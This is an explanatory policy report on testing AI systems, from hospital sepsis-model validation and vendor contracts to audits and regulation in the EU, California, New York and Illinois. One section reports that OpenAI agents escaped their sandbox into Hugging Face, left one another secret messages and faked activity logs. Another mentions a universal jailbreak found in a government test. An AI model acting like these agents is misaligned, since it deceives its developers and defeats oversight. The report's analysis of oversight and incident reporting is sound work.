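If the developer's answers are satisfactory, the hospital can run the system on last year's records. The uncertainty in the result depends mainly on the number of sepsis cases. The margin either way is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), the same allowance for chance that Burnat and Davidson's auditor made, where p is now the catch rate and n is the number of sepsis cases. The hospital has 200 cases a year, so three months of records would contain about 50. If the system caught 45 of those 50, or 90%, the margin would be about 8 percentage points, and the true rate would probably be between 82% and 98%. At the same catch rate, a full year of records would give a margin of about 4 points, and a margin of 2 points would take about 860 cases, or more than four years of records.

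The check takes mostly doctors' time, because they have to read the records of patients without warnings too. If they read all 1,160 records with warnings but only a random quarter of the other 8,840, they would spend about 560 hours instead of 1,700. But if the system missed 20 cases, they would find only about five of them. Their estimate of the number missed could easily range from 5 to 35, which would put the estimated catch rate anywhere from 84% to 97%. The hospital would do better to sample most heavily from patients who scored just below the alarm setting, where missed cases are likely to cluster.

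The formula fails when a test finds no errors, because it gives a margin of zero. The hospital can instead use the chance of n clean cases in a row, which is (1 − p)^n if the true error rate is p. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n clean cases the hospital can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/n. Supporting a claim of fewer than one error in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 clean cases. If one error turns up, the total needed rises to about 474,000.

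Pieces Technologies promised fewer than 1 severe hallucination in 100,000 and advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001%. The two figures are equal, so a buyer would have needed to know how a critical error differed from a severe one.

There were enough summaries for a test. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company had announced more than 5.4 million by the time it settled with the Texas attorney general in 2024, and at least four major Texas hospitals used the product. But reading 300,000 summaries at five minutes each would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. A hospital that read 1,000 and found no severe errors could rule out only severe error rates above 3 in 1,000, which is 300 times the advertised rate.

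A small test could still have exposed a large exaggeration. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, a hospital that read 3,000 summaries would have a 95% chance of finding at least one severe error, compared with 3% if the advertised rate were true. Finding one would therefore have been strong evidence against the claim, and reading the summaries would have taken about 250 hours.

Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* explains that the settlement requires Pieces to clearly disclose what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. It does not require any particular test. A definition would help a hospital design its own check, but only the auditor could determine whether the number was right. The agreement lasts five years, though Pieces told HIPAA Journal that the attorney general could end it after one year on request.

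### Running the system silently

Old records can make a system look more accurate than it is, because they may include notes and test results that staff entered hours after the event. In a silent run, the system scores current patients but nobody on the ward sees the scores, so staff carry on as before. Doctors later compare the scores with what happened to the patients.

A hospital has its best chance to test a prediction system before it goes live. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the second version of Epic's model at four US health systems that were already acting on its warnings. A warning might prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the study counted patients as having sepsis partly on the basis of those orders. Some warnings could therefore have been counted as correct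 because of the treatment they prompted. The effect was probably small, since recorded sepsis rates did not change and the hospitals had already been using the first version's alerts. The researchers would have preferred to test both versions without showing the alerts to staff, but the hospitals depended on them.

Dutta and colleagues ran the second version silently at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts before the hospital group considered using it. They trained the model on local records from early 2023, tested it on patients from 2024, and calculated beforehand how many patients they needed. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues ran it silently at three hospitals near Boston without training it on local records (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026).

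| Study | Version and setting | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Warnings that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, 2021 | First version, 38,455 stays | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Kamran and colleagues, before signs of treatment | First version, 77,582 stays | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |
| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | Second version, locally trained, in use, 227,091 visits | 0.82 to 0.92 | 60%, fixed by the researchers | 13% to 26% |
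| Dutta and colleagues | Second version, locally trained, silent, 198,494 visits | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | Second version, not locally trained, silent, 31,951 stays | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

Epic's own figures for the second version, an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86, held up well. The second version also outperformed the first at all four health systems in the 2026 study. But between 74% and 89% of its warnings were false, which a hospital that looked only at the AUC might not expect.

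Hospitals cannot safely copy each other's settings either. To catch 60% of cases, one health system in the 2026 study had to set the alarm to go off at a score of 14 and another at 37. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis during that time from the 60% calculation. These patients made up 30% of cases at the University of Michigan. If the system caught 60% of the remaining 70%, it caught only 42% of all cases there.

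The definition of sepsis also affected the results. Dutta and colleagues counted 5,832 cases under one standard definition and 2,366 under another, and the AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across the three definitions they tried. A hospital should choose the definition that matches how it will use the warnings before it sees the results.

The hospital also has to decide what counts as one warning. The system recalculates a patient's score every 15 minutes, so it can raise several warnings for the same person. Tuttle and colleagues found six false warnings for every correct one when they judged each hospital stay as a whole. They also checked, hour by hour, whether sepsis followed within eight hours, which is closer to what a nurse experiences. By that measure, there were 24 false warnings for every correct one, and the AUC dropped from 0.86 to 0.62.

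Researchers disagree about the remedy. Wong and colleagues recommend muting further alarms for a patient after the first, perhaps for eight hours. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because muting after early false alarms silenced later correct ones. Their result comes from one hospital group and an untrained version of the model, so a hospital planning to mute alarms should include muting in its own silent run.

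### Buying in stages and monitoring

After a good silent run, the hospital could switch on the warnings in two wards, then in half the hospital, and then everywhere. Before each stage, it should decide what result would make it stop, and it should pay only for the wards that use the system. If it picks the order of the wards at random, it can compare wards that have the warnings with wards that don't yet have them.

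Such a comparison can show whether patients get antibiotics sooner, but a single hospital is unlikely to learn whether the system saves lives. Suppose that 10% of patients with sepsis die and the warnings cut this to 8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the hospital would need about 3,200 sepsis patients in each group. At 200 cases a year, enrolling them would take 32 years, so many hospitals would have to pool their results.

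Once the system is in use, the number of warnings is the easiest thing to monitor. The hospital treats about 830 patients a month and would expect the system to flag about 97 of them. Chance alone would usually keep the number between 78 and 115, so 150 would mean that the patients, the records or the software had changed. Staff complaints are useful too. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that the University of Michigan's hospital paused Epic's alerts in April 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, after nurses complained that there were too many.

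The system could be flagging the wrong patients even if the number of warnings stays steady, so doctors still need to read a sample of records from patients without warnings. The hospital should also check that it is running the version it tested.

### What the contract can secure

The hospital can act on a bad result only if its contract allows it. The most helpful terms would be a performance warranty, a right to audit, notice of changes, and a sufficiently high liability cap. Morgan Lewis's *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* reports that sophisticated buyers are pressing for performance warranties and audit rights, and that vendors resist some of these demands.

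The best available figures come from TermScout, a company that rates technology contracts. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* compares TermScout's data on AI vendors with the wider market for subscription software. The article is undated and does not give the number of AI contracts, so the percentages are only a rough guide. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) covers notice of changes, based on the terms of six companies that supply language models.

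| Term | What the hospital might ask for | What customers usually get |
|---|---|---|
| Performance warranty | A refund if the system catches 172 or fewer of 200 cases | 17% of AI contracts warrant that the product matches its documentation, against 42% for subscription software |
| Legal compliance | A promise to obey the laws that apply to the product | 17% of AI contracts promise to comply with all applicable laws, against 36% |
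| Audit right | Access to every test run, or a visit by an assessor | Some large buyers negotiate it |
| Notice of changes | Thirty days' warning, with both versions available | None of the model suppliers' contracts promises it |
| Liability cap | A higher limit for harm to patients | 88% of AI vendors cap their own liability, against 81% |

Vendors argue that they cannot warrant a system whose outputs depend partly on chance. A warranty based on 200 cases largely answers this objection because it allows for bad luck. Suppose the licence costs $100,000 and the developer must refund it if the system fails. A developer whose system truly catches 90% of cases has a 4% chance of failing and expects to lose $4,000. If the system catches only 80%, it will almost certainly fail, and the developer expects to lose about $99,000. A developer's willingness to sign is therefore evidence that the system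 works. An honest developer might still refuse if it feared that nurses would not take readings often enough, so the warranty should also state the hospital's duties.

Caps on liability limit what a hospital can recover. If the cap equals a year's fees of $100,000 and a missed case costs the hospital $1 million, the developer pays $100,000 and the hospital bears the other $900,000. Once the developer reaches the cap, it owes nothing under the contract for further failures. Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability* (2026) suggests keeping ordinary defects under the general cap and setting separate or higher caps for particular risks, such as breaches of data protection or regulations. A hospital could ask for a separate or higher cap for injuries to patients.

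Customers of language models most clearly lack a contract term that requires notice of changes. Every contract in *Auditing a Moving Target* lets the supplier change or discontinue the service. Anthropic promises 60 days' notice before it retires a model, but the promise is in its documentation, which it can rewrite, not in its commercial terms. Four of the six companies offer fixed versions that are meant to stay the same, so their customers can avoid the general names that suppliers redirect to newer models. Even a fixed version may answer differently after the supplier changes its computers, which OpenAI says happens a few times a year.

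Governments buy enough to ask for better terms than most customers get. In 2026 the General Services Administration, the US federal government's main purchasing agency, proposed a clause that would give agencies side-by-side access to the old and new models for 30 days after a major change and 15 days after a minor one, according to tianpan.co's *AI Procurement Clauses Lawyers Haven't Learned to Ask For* (2026). Most commercial contracts offer no such period and do not define a major change.

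Thirty days would be too short for the hospital to test a new version on new patients, because it would see only about 16 cases of sepsis, which gives a margin of error of 15 percentage points. But if it had kept the records from its silent run, with the doctors' verdicts, it could test the new version on all 200 of those cases in a day. The hospital should not share those records with the developer.

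### Hiring someone to test

Many customers don't have the doctors or statisticians for this work. In February 2025 Singapore began the Global AI Assurance Pilot to find out how outside firms could do it for them. The pilot matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*. The foundation belongs to Singapore's media and technology regulator. Participants came from Singapore and eight other places, and worked in ten industries, including banking and healthcare. Every application had to be in use or about to be, and the tester had to examine the whole application, not just its language model.

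The testers rarely used standard benchmarks, except to check whether applications for the public produced harmful content. Nobody had suitable test data ready, so they usually created their own for each application, and deciding what to test took considerable effort. Most used human reviewers, other language models as judges, or both. The foundation concludes that people alone cannot review enough outputs, but that model judges need checking against human verdicts. If a judge missed half of the severe errors, testing a claim like that of Pieces would require 600,000 clean summaries instead of 300,000.

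The pilot collected good practice but did not measure how much customers gain from testing. Organisations that join such a scheme are probably keener on testing than most. Singapore has continued the work in a testing programme that began in July 2025 and was still running in May 2026, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026).

An outside reviewer can also check whether anyone needs the system. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a review that combines interviews with everyone involved, from managers to the people affected, and a grading scale for each stage of the work. The researchers tried it on a large company's tool for labelling documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. A manager at the company said it had built its tool partly to show that it was doing something with AI. A designer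 described "building something that no one was asking for", and the company never put the tool into use. At the housing agency, a staff member who used the tool wanted to know how it affected people but had no way to find out.

An accuracy test would not have produced these useful findings. But the researchers interviewed only 11 people about the two systems and did not examine performance data for either one. Some of the six experts they consulted said the method would need changes for companies that use another company's model, as most customers do.

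Kim and colleagues also concluded that organisations currently have little incentive to commission such a review. One expert, a lawyer at a large car company, could not "fathom any organization" they had worked with agreeing to one. The conclusion is more believable because it is bad news for firms that could sell such reviews, and one of them, the accounting firm PwC, sponsored the research centre that helped to fund the study.

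### When a customer would rather not know

Cost is the simplest reason not to test. If a doctor's time costs $150 an hour, reading 10,000 records would cost the hospital about $250,000, or two and a half times the yearly licence fee in the earlier example. Each hospital would prefer that another hospital run the test and publish the result. Wong and colleagues (2026) note that health systems commonly adopt sepsis models without testing them locally.

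A test is also of little use to a customer that cannot act on the result. If the sepsis system comes bundled with the hospital's records software, or the hospital has signed a five-year contract it cannot end early, the hospital will not get its money back when the system tests badly. It will also have a document that a patient's lawyer could use, and perhaps a legal duty to respond to the result.

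Continuing to use a poor product does not prove that a customer preferred not to check how well it worked. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used the first version of Epic's model, years after the Michigan study and the release of a better version. Some may have avoided checking, but others may have lacked the staff to train and test the replacement.

Customers have the most reason to want the truth before they sign, when a bad result saves them money. A hospital can keep some of that incentive after signing if its contract includes a refund clause and a right to cancel. It can also give responsibility for the tests to someone other than the manager who chose the system, and have its board agree in advance on what result would make the hospital switch the system off.

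## What a regulator can require and check

A hospital can decline to buy a system, but it usually cannot force the developer to hand over test results or punish the developer for exaggerating them. A regulator can do both if the law gives it the power. The table lists a regulator's main tools from most to least dependent on the developer's word.

| Tool | What the regulator takes on trust | Where it is in use |
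|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | The test, the result and the conclusion | Hiring software under the EU's AI Act |
| Mandatory disclosure | That the published account is true and complete | California's law on frontier AI |
| Incident reports | That the developer noticed the incident and classified it correctly | California's law on frontier AI |
| Mandatory outside audit | That the auditor saw what mattered and was free to report it | New York City; Illinois from 2028 |
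| Government testing | That the version tested is the version on sale | US and UK testing institutes |
| Staged permission | Little, if someone independent checks the early cases | Utah's prescribing pilot |

### When a fine deters

A developer that thinks only about money will tell the truth if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from overstating

Suppose the sepsis developer can earn an extra $2 million by overstating its catch rate, and the fine is $5 million. The chance of detection must exceed 40% for the fine to deter it. At 30%, the developer would pay $1.5 million on average and still gain $500,000. If the regulator could also take back the $2 million, a 29% chance would be enough.

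Detection here means every step needed to fine a developer for a false claim. Someone must report the claim, and the regulator must recognise that it is false, prove it and impose the fine. If each of these four steps succeeds 80% of the time, the developer pays in only 41% of cases.

A regulator can raise the chance of catching a false claim by running more tests. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) models an inspector who checks whether an AI company has removed people's data from a trained model at their request. The inspector runs several tests and treats a single failure as a violation. In the sepsis case, if each test had a 10% chance of exposing the false claim, five independent tests would together have a 41% chance.

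Lin and colleagues find that an inspector gets better value by announcing how intensively it will inspect than by keeping this secret. A developer that expects five tests can work out that lying would leave it worse off, whereas one that has to guess might expect only two, which would give a 19% chance of detection. A regulator can still follow Burnat and Davidson's advice to keep audit dates secret, because it can announce the number of tests without the dates. It then has to carry out all the tests it announced, even when everyone seems to be complying and the tests look like a waste of money.

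In their model, the inspector can also sometimes inspect less as deletion requests increase, because companies then remove data less thoroughly and are easier to catch. Inspecting less would save money but mean accepting worse compliance, so a regulator should decide whether it prefers lower spending or better compliance.

### Developers that assess themselves

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the developers of most high-risk systems, including hiring software, check their own compliance and sign a declaration. Some biometric systems need an outside certifier unless the developer follows official standards. If AI is part of a product that already needs outside certification, it is checked through that process. The sepsis system would normally need a certifier, because EU rules on medical devices usually require one for software that guides diagnosis or treatment.

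A self-declaration is weak evidence, but it gives the regulator a signed statement and a file of supporting documents to inspect later. Most of the Act's high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, took effect earlier. Developers' duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through experts it appoints, restrict or withdraw a model, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

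A voluntary code of practice helps developers show that they comply. For the most capable models, it calls for independent evaluation as well as the developer's own. A developer can skip the independent evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it looked for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. The second exception could matter a great deal while so few people are qualified to assess frontier models.

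California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, relies on disclosure. According to CalMatters (2025), large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks and respond to serious incidents, and the law protects employees who assess such risks and report a danger. An analysis by the California State Assembly defines catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to the analysis, the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage these risks.

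A developer can therefore comply by publishing a weak plan. If it publishes a strong plan and fails to follow it, the state can fine it. This gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise little, although customers and journalists can compare companies' plans.

The state also receives some information that the public does not. SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, according to the text quoted in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. But Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, told a hearing in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reports.

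### Why the Hugging Face break-in did not trigger a report

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI disclosed it publicly. It also told law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. But an official from the Office of Emergency Services told an August hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report.

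Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. It does so outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

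The break-in caused no known death, injury or catastrophic damage, so only deception could apply. Writing in July, Arnold and Llerena thought it unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had simply used every available means to finish their task. METR's investigation later found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which makes deception easier to establish.

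The law excludes only safety evaluations designed to elicit deception. KQED says it expressly excludes the kind OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was testing hacking ability. Arnold and Llerena therefore think the break-in arguably met this part of the definition. They think the hardest requirement to meet is a materially higher catastrophic risk, because the agents did limited financial damage and were a long way from causing mass injury.

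The definition is circular in practice. The state needs details to judge whether an incident involved deception or increased the risk of catastrophe, but it is entitled to those details only if the incident meets the definition. The developer therefore makes that judgement first, and it has an interest in deciding that no report is due.

Lawmakers had considered broader rules. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments to SB 53 limited certain categories to incidents that cause harm. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. SB 1047 would also have required annual outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. OpenAI opposed that bill. Since the break-in, it has called for SB 53 to be strengthened.

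Illinois and New York State use the same definition. Illinois will give developers only 72 hours to report, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger, but the shorter deadline doesn't apply to incidents outside the definition. Even when a report is mandatory, Illinois requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. Such a report would have given the state less information than OpenAI's blog post did.

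Arnold and Llerena want developers to report model thefts and losses of control even when nobody is hurt, along with events that reveal unexpected abilities or security failures. For less urgent incidents, a developer could send a short notice at once and a full account later. Covering all these events would produce many more reports, and an office without the staff to read them would learn little. They also warn that if a duty to report depends on what a company's own assessment finds, the company has a reason to assess less. A minimum standard for those assessments would reduce that incentive.

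### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools to have them independently audited every year, publish the results and tell applicants about the tools. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the group selected most often. If a tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. US employment lawyers commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

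For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched employers' websites and job advertisements in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. Among the 267 that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

These numbers are low, but nobody can say how many employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers can use the same software differently, so that only one needs an audit, and each employer decides for itself whether its use is covered. When the researchers asked employers about the results, 26 replied, and 23 of them said the law did not apply to them. The researchers call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds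 no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one.

The city could remove much of this uncertainty by making every employer of a certain size declare whether it uses such a tool and how much weight it gives the score. An employer could still lie, but an inspector or a former employee could then contradict its declaration.

The published audits were probably not typical either. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios fell below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market have ratios below that. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though the researchers could not find out why.

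An employer with a bad result may well risk less by illegally withholding it than by publishing it. The fine is $500 to $1,500 a day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. Publishing the result could give rejected applicants the evidence for a lawsuit that costs the employer far more.

The law also places the duty on employers, though most of them lease their software from a developer. Neither the employer nor its auditor can usually see the developer's training data or how the tool works. The city chose employers partly because it has power over them but not over software companies based elsewhere.

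### How the city enforced its law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of this work and called its enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. It also reports that 75% of the staff's test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department.

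A telephone complaint about a faulty audit had a 25% chance of reaching the department, which then had perhaps a 6% chance of finding the fault. The complaint therefore had roughly a 1.5% chance of exposing the fault, so even with the maximum annual fine, the deterrent was an expected penalty of only about $8,000. The true figure could be higher, because the 17 problems are unconfirmed and people can also complain online.

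Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the helpline told one test caller to take the complaint to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. They also report that the 32 companies came from lists of published audits compiled by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. The department's review therefore left out employers that had published nothing.

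The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had to rely on complaints because its resources were limited. It fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, including better training, clearer instructions for complaints and more use of the city's technical experts. It refused to study why complaints were so rare, to set up ways of finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate all 17 potential problems.

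The lack of complaints is poor evidence that employers comply, because rejected applicants do not see how much weight the employer gave the software's score and so cannot know whether the law applied. Sources also disagree on whether the department can act without a complaint. *Null Compliance* says that the law gives it no proactive powers of investigation, while the comptroller concluded that it can enforce the law proactively but rarely does.

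### Illinois's annual audits

Illinois has gone further than California by requiring outside audits of frontier developers. The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026 with the support of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Korea Times. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 calculations. From 2028, each must publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year.

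The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for its work, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes. The developer can insist that the auditor read sensitive material on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

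Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the information itself. The state's emergency agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy, so they may know less about the company than the auditor. The Act would be stronger if it let the state read the full report under the same security rules as the auditor.

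The larger limitation is the audit's scope. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's requirements, including the developer's own framework, and assesses the developer's internal controls, but does not have to decide whether the models are safe. If a developer promised to test its most capable internal model for dangerous hacking abilities once a year, an auditor could confirm that it kept the promise even if the model improved so fast that a yearly test was nearly useless.

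This kind of audit can still expose a company that falsely claims to run tests, which a disclosure law alone would probably not do. The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it excuses those made reasonably and in good faith. If a developer breaks the main rules, the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

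### Testing by governments

A government that tests a system itself does not have to rely on an assessor the developer has picked. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026. In six hours, the institute's experts found a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round the model's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed this. The institute could not properly test the final version, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's word about the safeguards it released.

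The UK institute had no power to delay the release. A regulator could require the developer to submit the final version and wait for the test results before releasing it. A company with a fixed launch date will dislike waiting, but it could submit the system earlier or limit later changes to those the institute has time to retest.

The US equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also works through voluntary agreements. By May 2026 it had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) points out that CAISI calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government and concentrates on national security, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. Hatheway concludes that its tests may be rigorous but are not independent of the industry. Because CAISI needs companies' permission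 to test, it has some of the same reasons for tact as METR, though it does not depend on the companies for funding.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page agreement on controlling frontier AI. The National Law Review describes its four layers. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent committee of its board to make sure the company fixes any problems.

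The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It sets no penalties, names no agency to supervise the companies and does not require them to publish the audits. It also does not define who counts as independent or specify what an auditor must test. A company that ignored it would risk little more than its reputation, though one that falsely advertised an audit might face the same kind of deception case as Workado.

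The board committee is a useful idea because it lets bad news reach people who can overrule the managers responsible for a launch, but the accord does not specify what the committee must do with that news. According to the accord, it may make sense to turn the commitments into law later. Companies that have promised to hire outside auditors will find such a law harder to oppose.

### Permission in stages

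A regulator can also let a developer start small and allow more as evidence builds up. Utah already let one company's AI renew prescriptions for chronic conditions, and in October 2026 it began a separate pilot in which Nolla Health's AI system issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), the system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A doctor must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a doctor reviews each decision afterwards. After that, doctors check a weekly sample.

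If the first 100 patients' prescriptions contain no serious errors, the state can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3%. After 500 without an error, the limit falls to 0.6%. If the system made one dangerous choice in every 1,000 prescriptions, there would still be a 61% chance of finding none in the first 500. That may be acceptable for acne creams but would not be for drugs that can kill.

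The evidence also depends on the doctors. Doctors who work for the company have reasons to be lenient, and doctors who approve prescriptions all day without finding a fault may stop reading carefully. The state could test their attention by slipping in a few prescriptions it knows are wrong.

The same approach would suit the sepsis system. A regulator could allow it in three hospitals the size of the one in the example, which together see about 50 sepsis cases a month. Four months would provide about 200 cases, enough for the test in the rewritten claim. If the system failed, the regulator could withdraw permission while only three hospitals depended on it, which is much easier than removing it from hundreds. But other hospitals would have to wait for a system that might save lives, and a small developer would have to survive on fees from three customers.

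### When users' trust depends on the regulator

Good tools help only if the regulator wants to use them. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a three-player game. A user decides whether to adopt an AI system, a developer whether to follow the safety rules, and a regulator whether to enforce them. The table shows what each player gains when the user adopts the system regardless, monitoring is cheap and unsafe AI harms the user.

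| Developer | Regulator | User's gain | Developer's gain | Regulator's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rules | Strict | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Follows the rules | Lenient | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Breaks the rules | Strict | −0.4 | 2.5 | 3, plus any reward for catching the developer |
| Breaks the rules | Lenient | −0.4 | 4 | 4 |

The developer saves 0.5 by breaking the rules and pays a fine of 1.5 if the regulator is strict. The deterrence condition therefore implies that it will follow the rules if it expects enforcement more than a third of the time. But the regulator spends 0.5 on monitoring and another 0.5 on punishing an offender, so it does better by being lenient unless someone, such as the government, rewards it with more than 1 for each offender it catches. Even then, once developers follow the rules, the regulator has no offenders to catch and earns no reward for being strict.

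Now suppose that users know the regulator's record and adopt AI only if the regulator is strict. A lenient regulator gets nothing, because nobody uses the product, while a strict one still gets 3.5 from a developer that follows the rules. The regulator therefore enforces the rules, the developer follows them, and the user gains 4. But if monitoring costs 5 instead of 0.5, a strict regulator loses 1 when the developer follows the rules, so it prefers to be lenient and users stay away.

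Buscemi and colleagues then had language models play the three roles. With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, making trust conditional led to more trust and more compliance in single-round games. With Mistral Large, it led users to refuse trust and developers to break the rules. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o's developers and regulators began by cooperating but did so less as the game went on, while cooperation by Mistral's fell early and then recovered. Results that change this much with the choice of model are weak evidence of how people would behave. The payoffs are more informative, because a reader can see which assumption produces each result.

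The game's most doubtful assumption is that users know how strict the regulator is. Applicants in New York had no easy way to learn that the city's department was missing faults until the comptroller reported it, more than two years after the law took effect. The game also treats all developers as one average developer, so it leaves out competition between them and the chance that some will move to avoid strict rules. Finally, it assumes that users can always refuse the product, which is usually not true of a patient on a ward with the sepsis system or an applicant who needs a job.

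In the model, the regulator also benefits whenever people adopt AI, for instance because taxes on AI sales fund it. Such a regulator has a reason to reassure the public whether or not the products are safe. Illinois has chosen a better arrangement, in which its large frontier developers will share the cost of administering the Act. The agency's budget will therefore depend on its workload rather than on AI sales.

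### Where regulators fall short

Money is one limit on what a regulator can check. New York City's department said it waited for complaints because it lacked resources, and an agency that supervises frontier developers has to hire from a much smaller pool of experts. Hatheway writes that nearly 70% of people completing doctorates in AI now go straight to the private sector. Fees from developers can help, but an agency that cannot match companies' salaries may still lose its best staff to the firms it supervises.

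Penalties can also be too small to deter lying. The table applies the deterrence condition to a lie worth $2 million, using the maximum penalty for a single violation.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, one continuing violation for a year | $547,500 | No chance is high enough |
| California's SB 53, as passed | $1 million | No chance is high enough |
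| California's SB 53, before amendment | $10 million | 20% |
| Illinois, first violation | $1 million | No chance is high enough |
| Illinois, later violations | $3 million | 67% |
| EU, general-purpose model, developer with $10 billion in sales | $300 million | 0.7% |

A regulator that proved several violations could collect more, and a company caught lying would also lose customers and perhaps face lawsuits. But frontier developers earn billions of dollars a year, so a misleading safety claim could be worth far more than $2 million to them. A fine linked to turnover is much more likely than a fixed sum to deter them.

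The maximum penalty in California's SB 53 fell from $10 million to $1 million while the bill was before the legislature, one of several changes that softened it. KQED reported that the changes were meant to overcome industry opposition. Such influence comes before the regulator starts work, and it is hard to distinguish from ordinary compromise. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill and had seen the governor veto a stronger one, defends SB 53 as a meaningful law that the governor was willing to sign.

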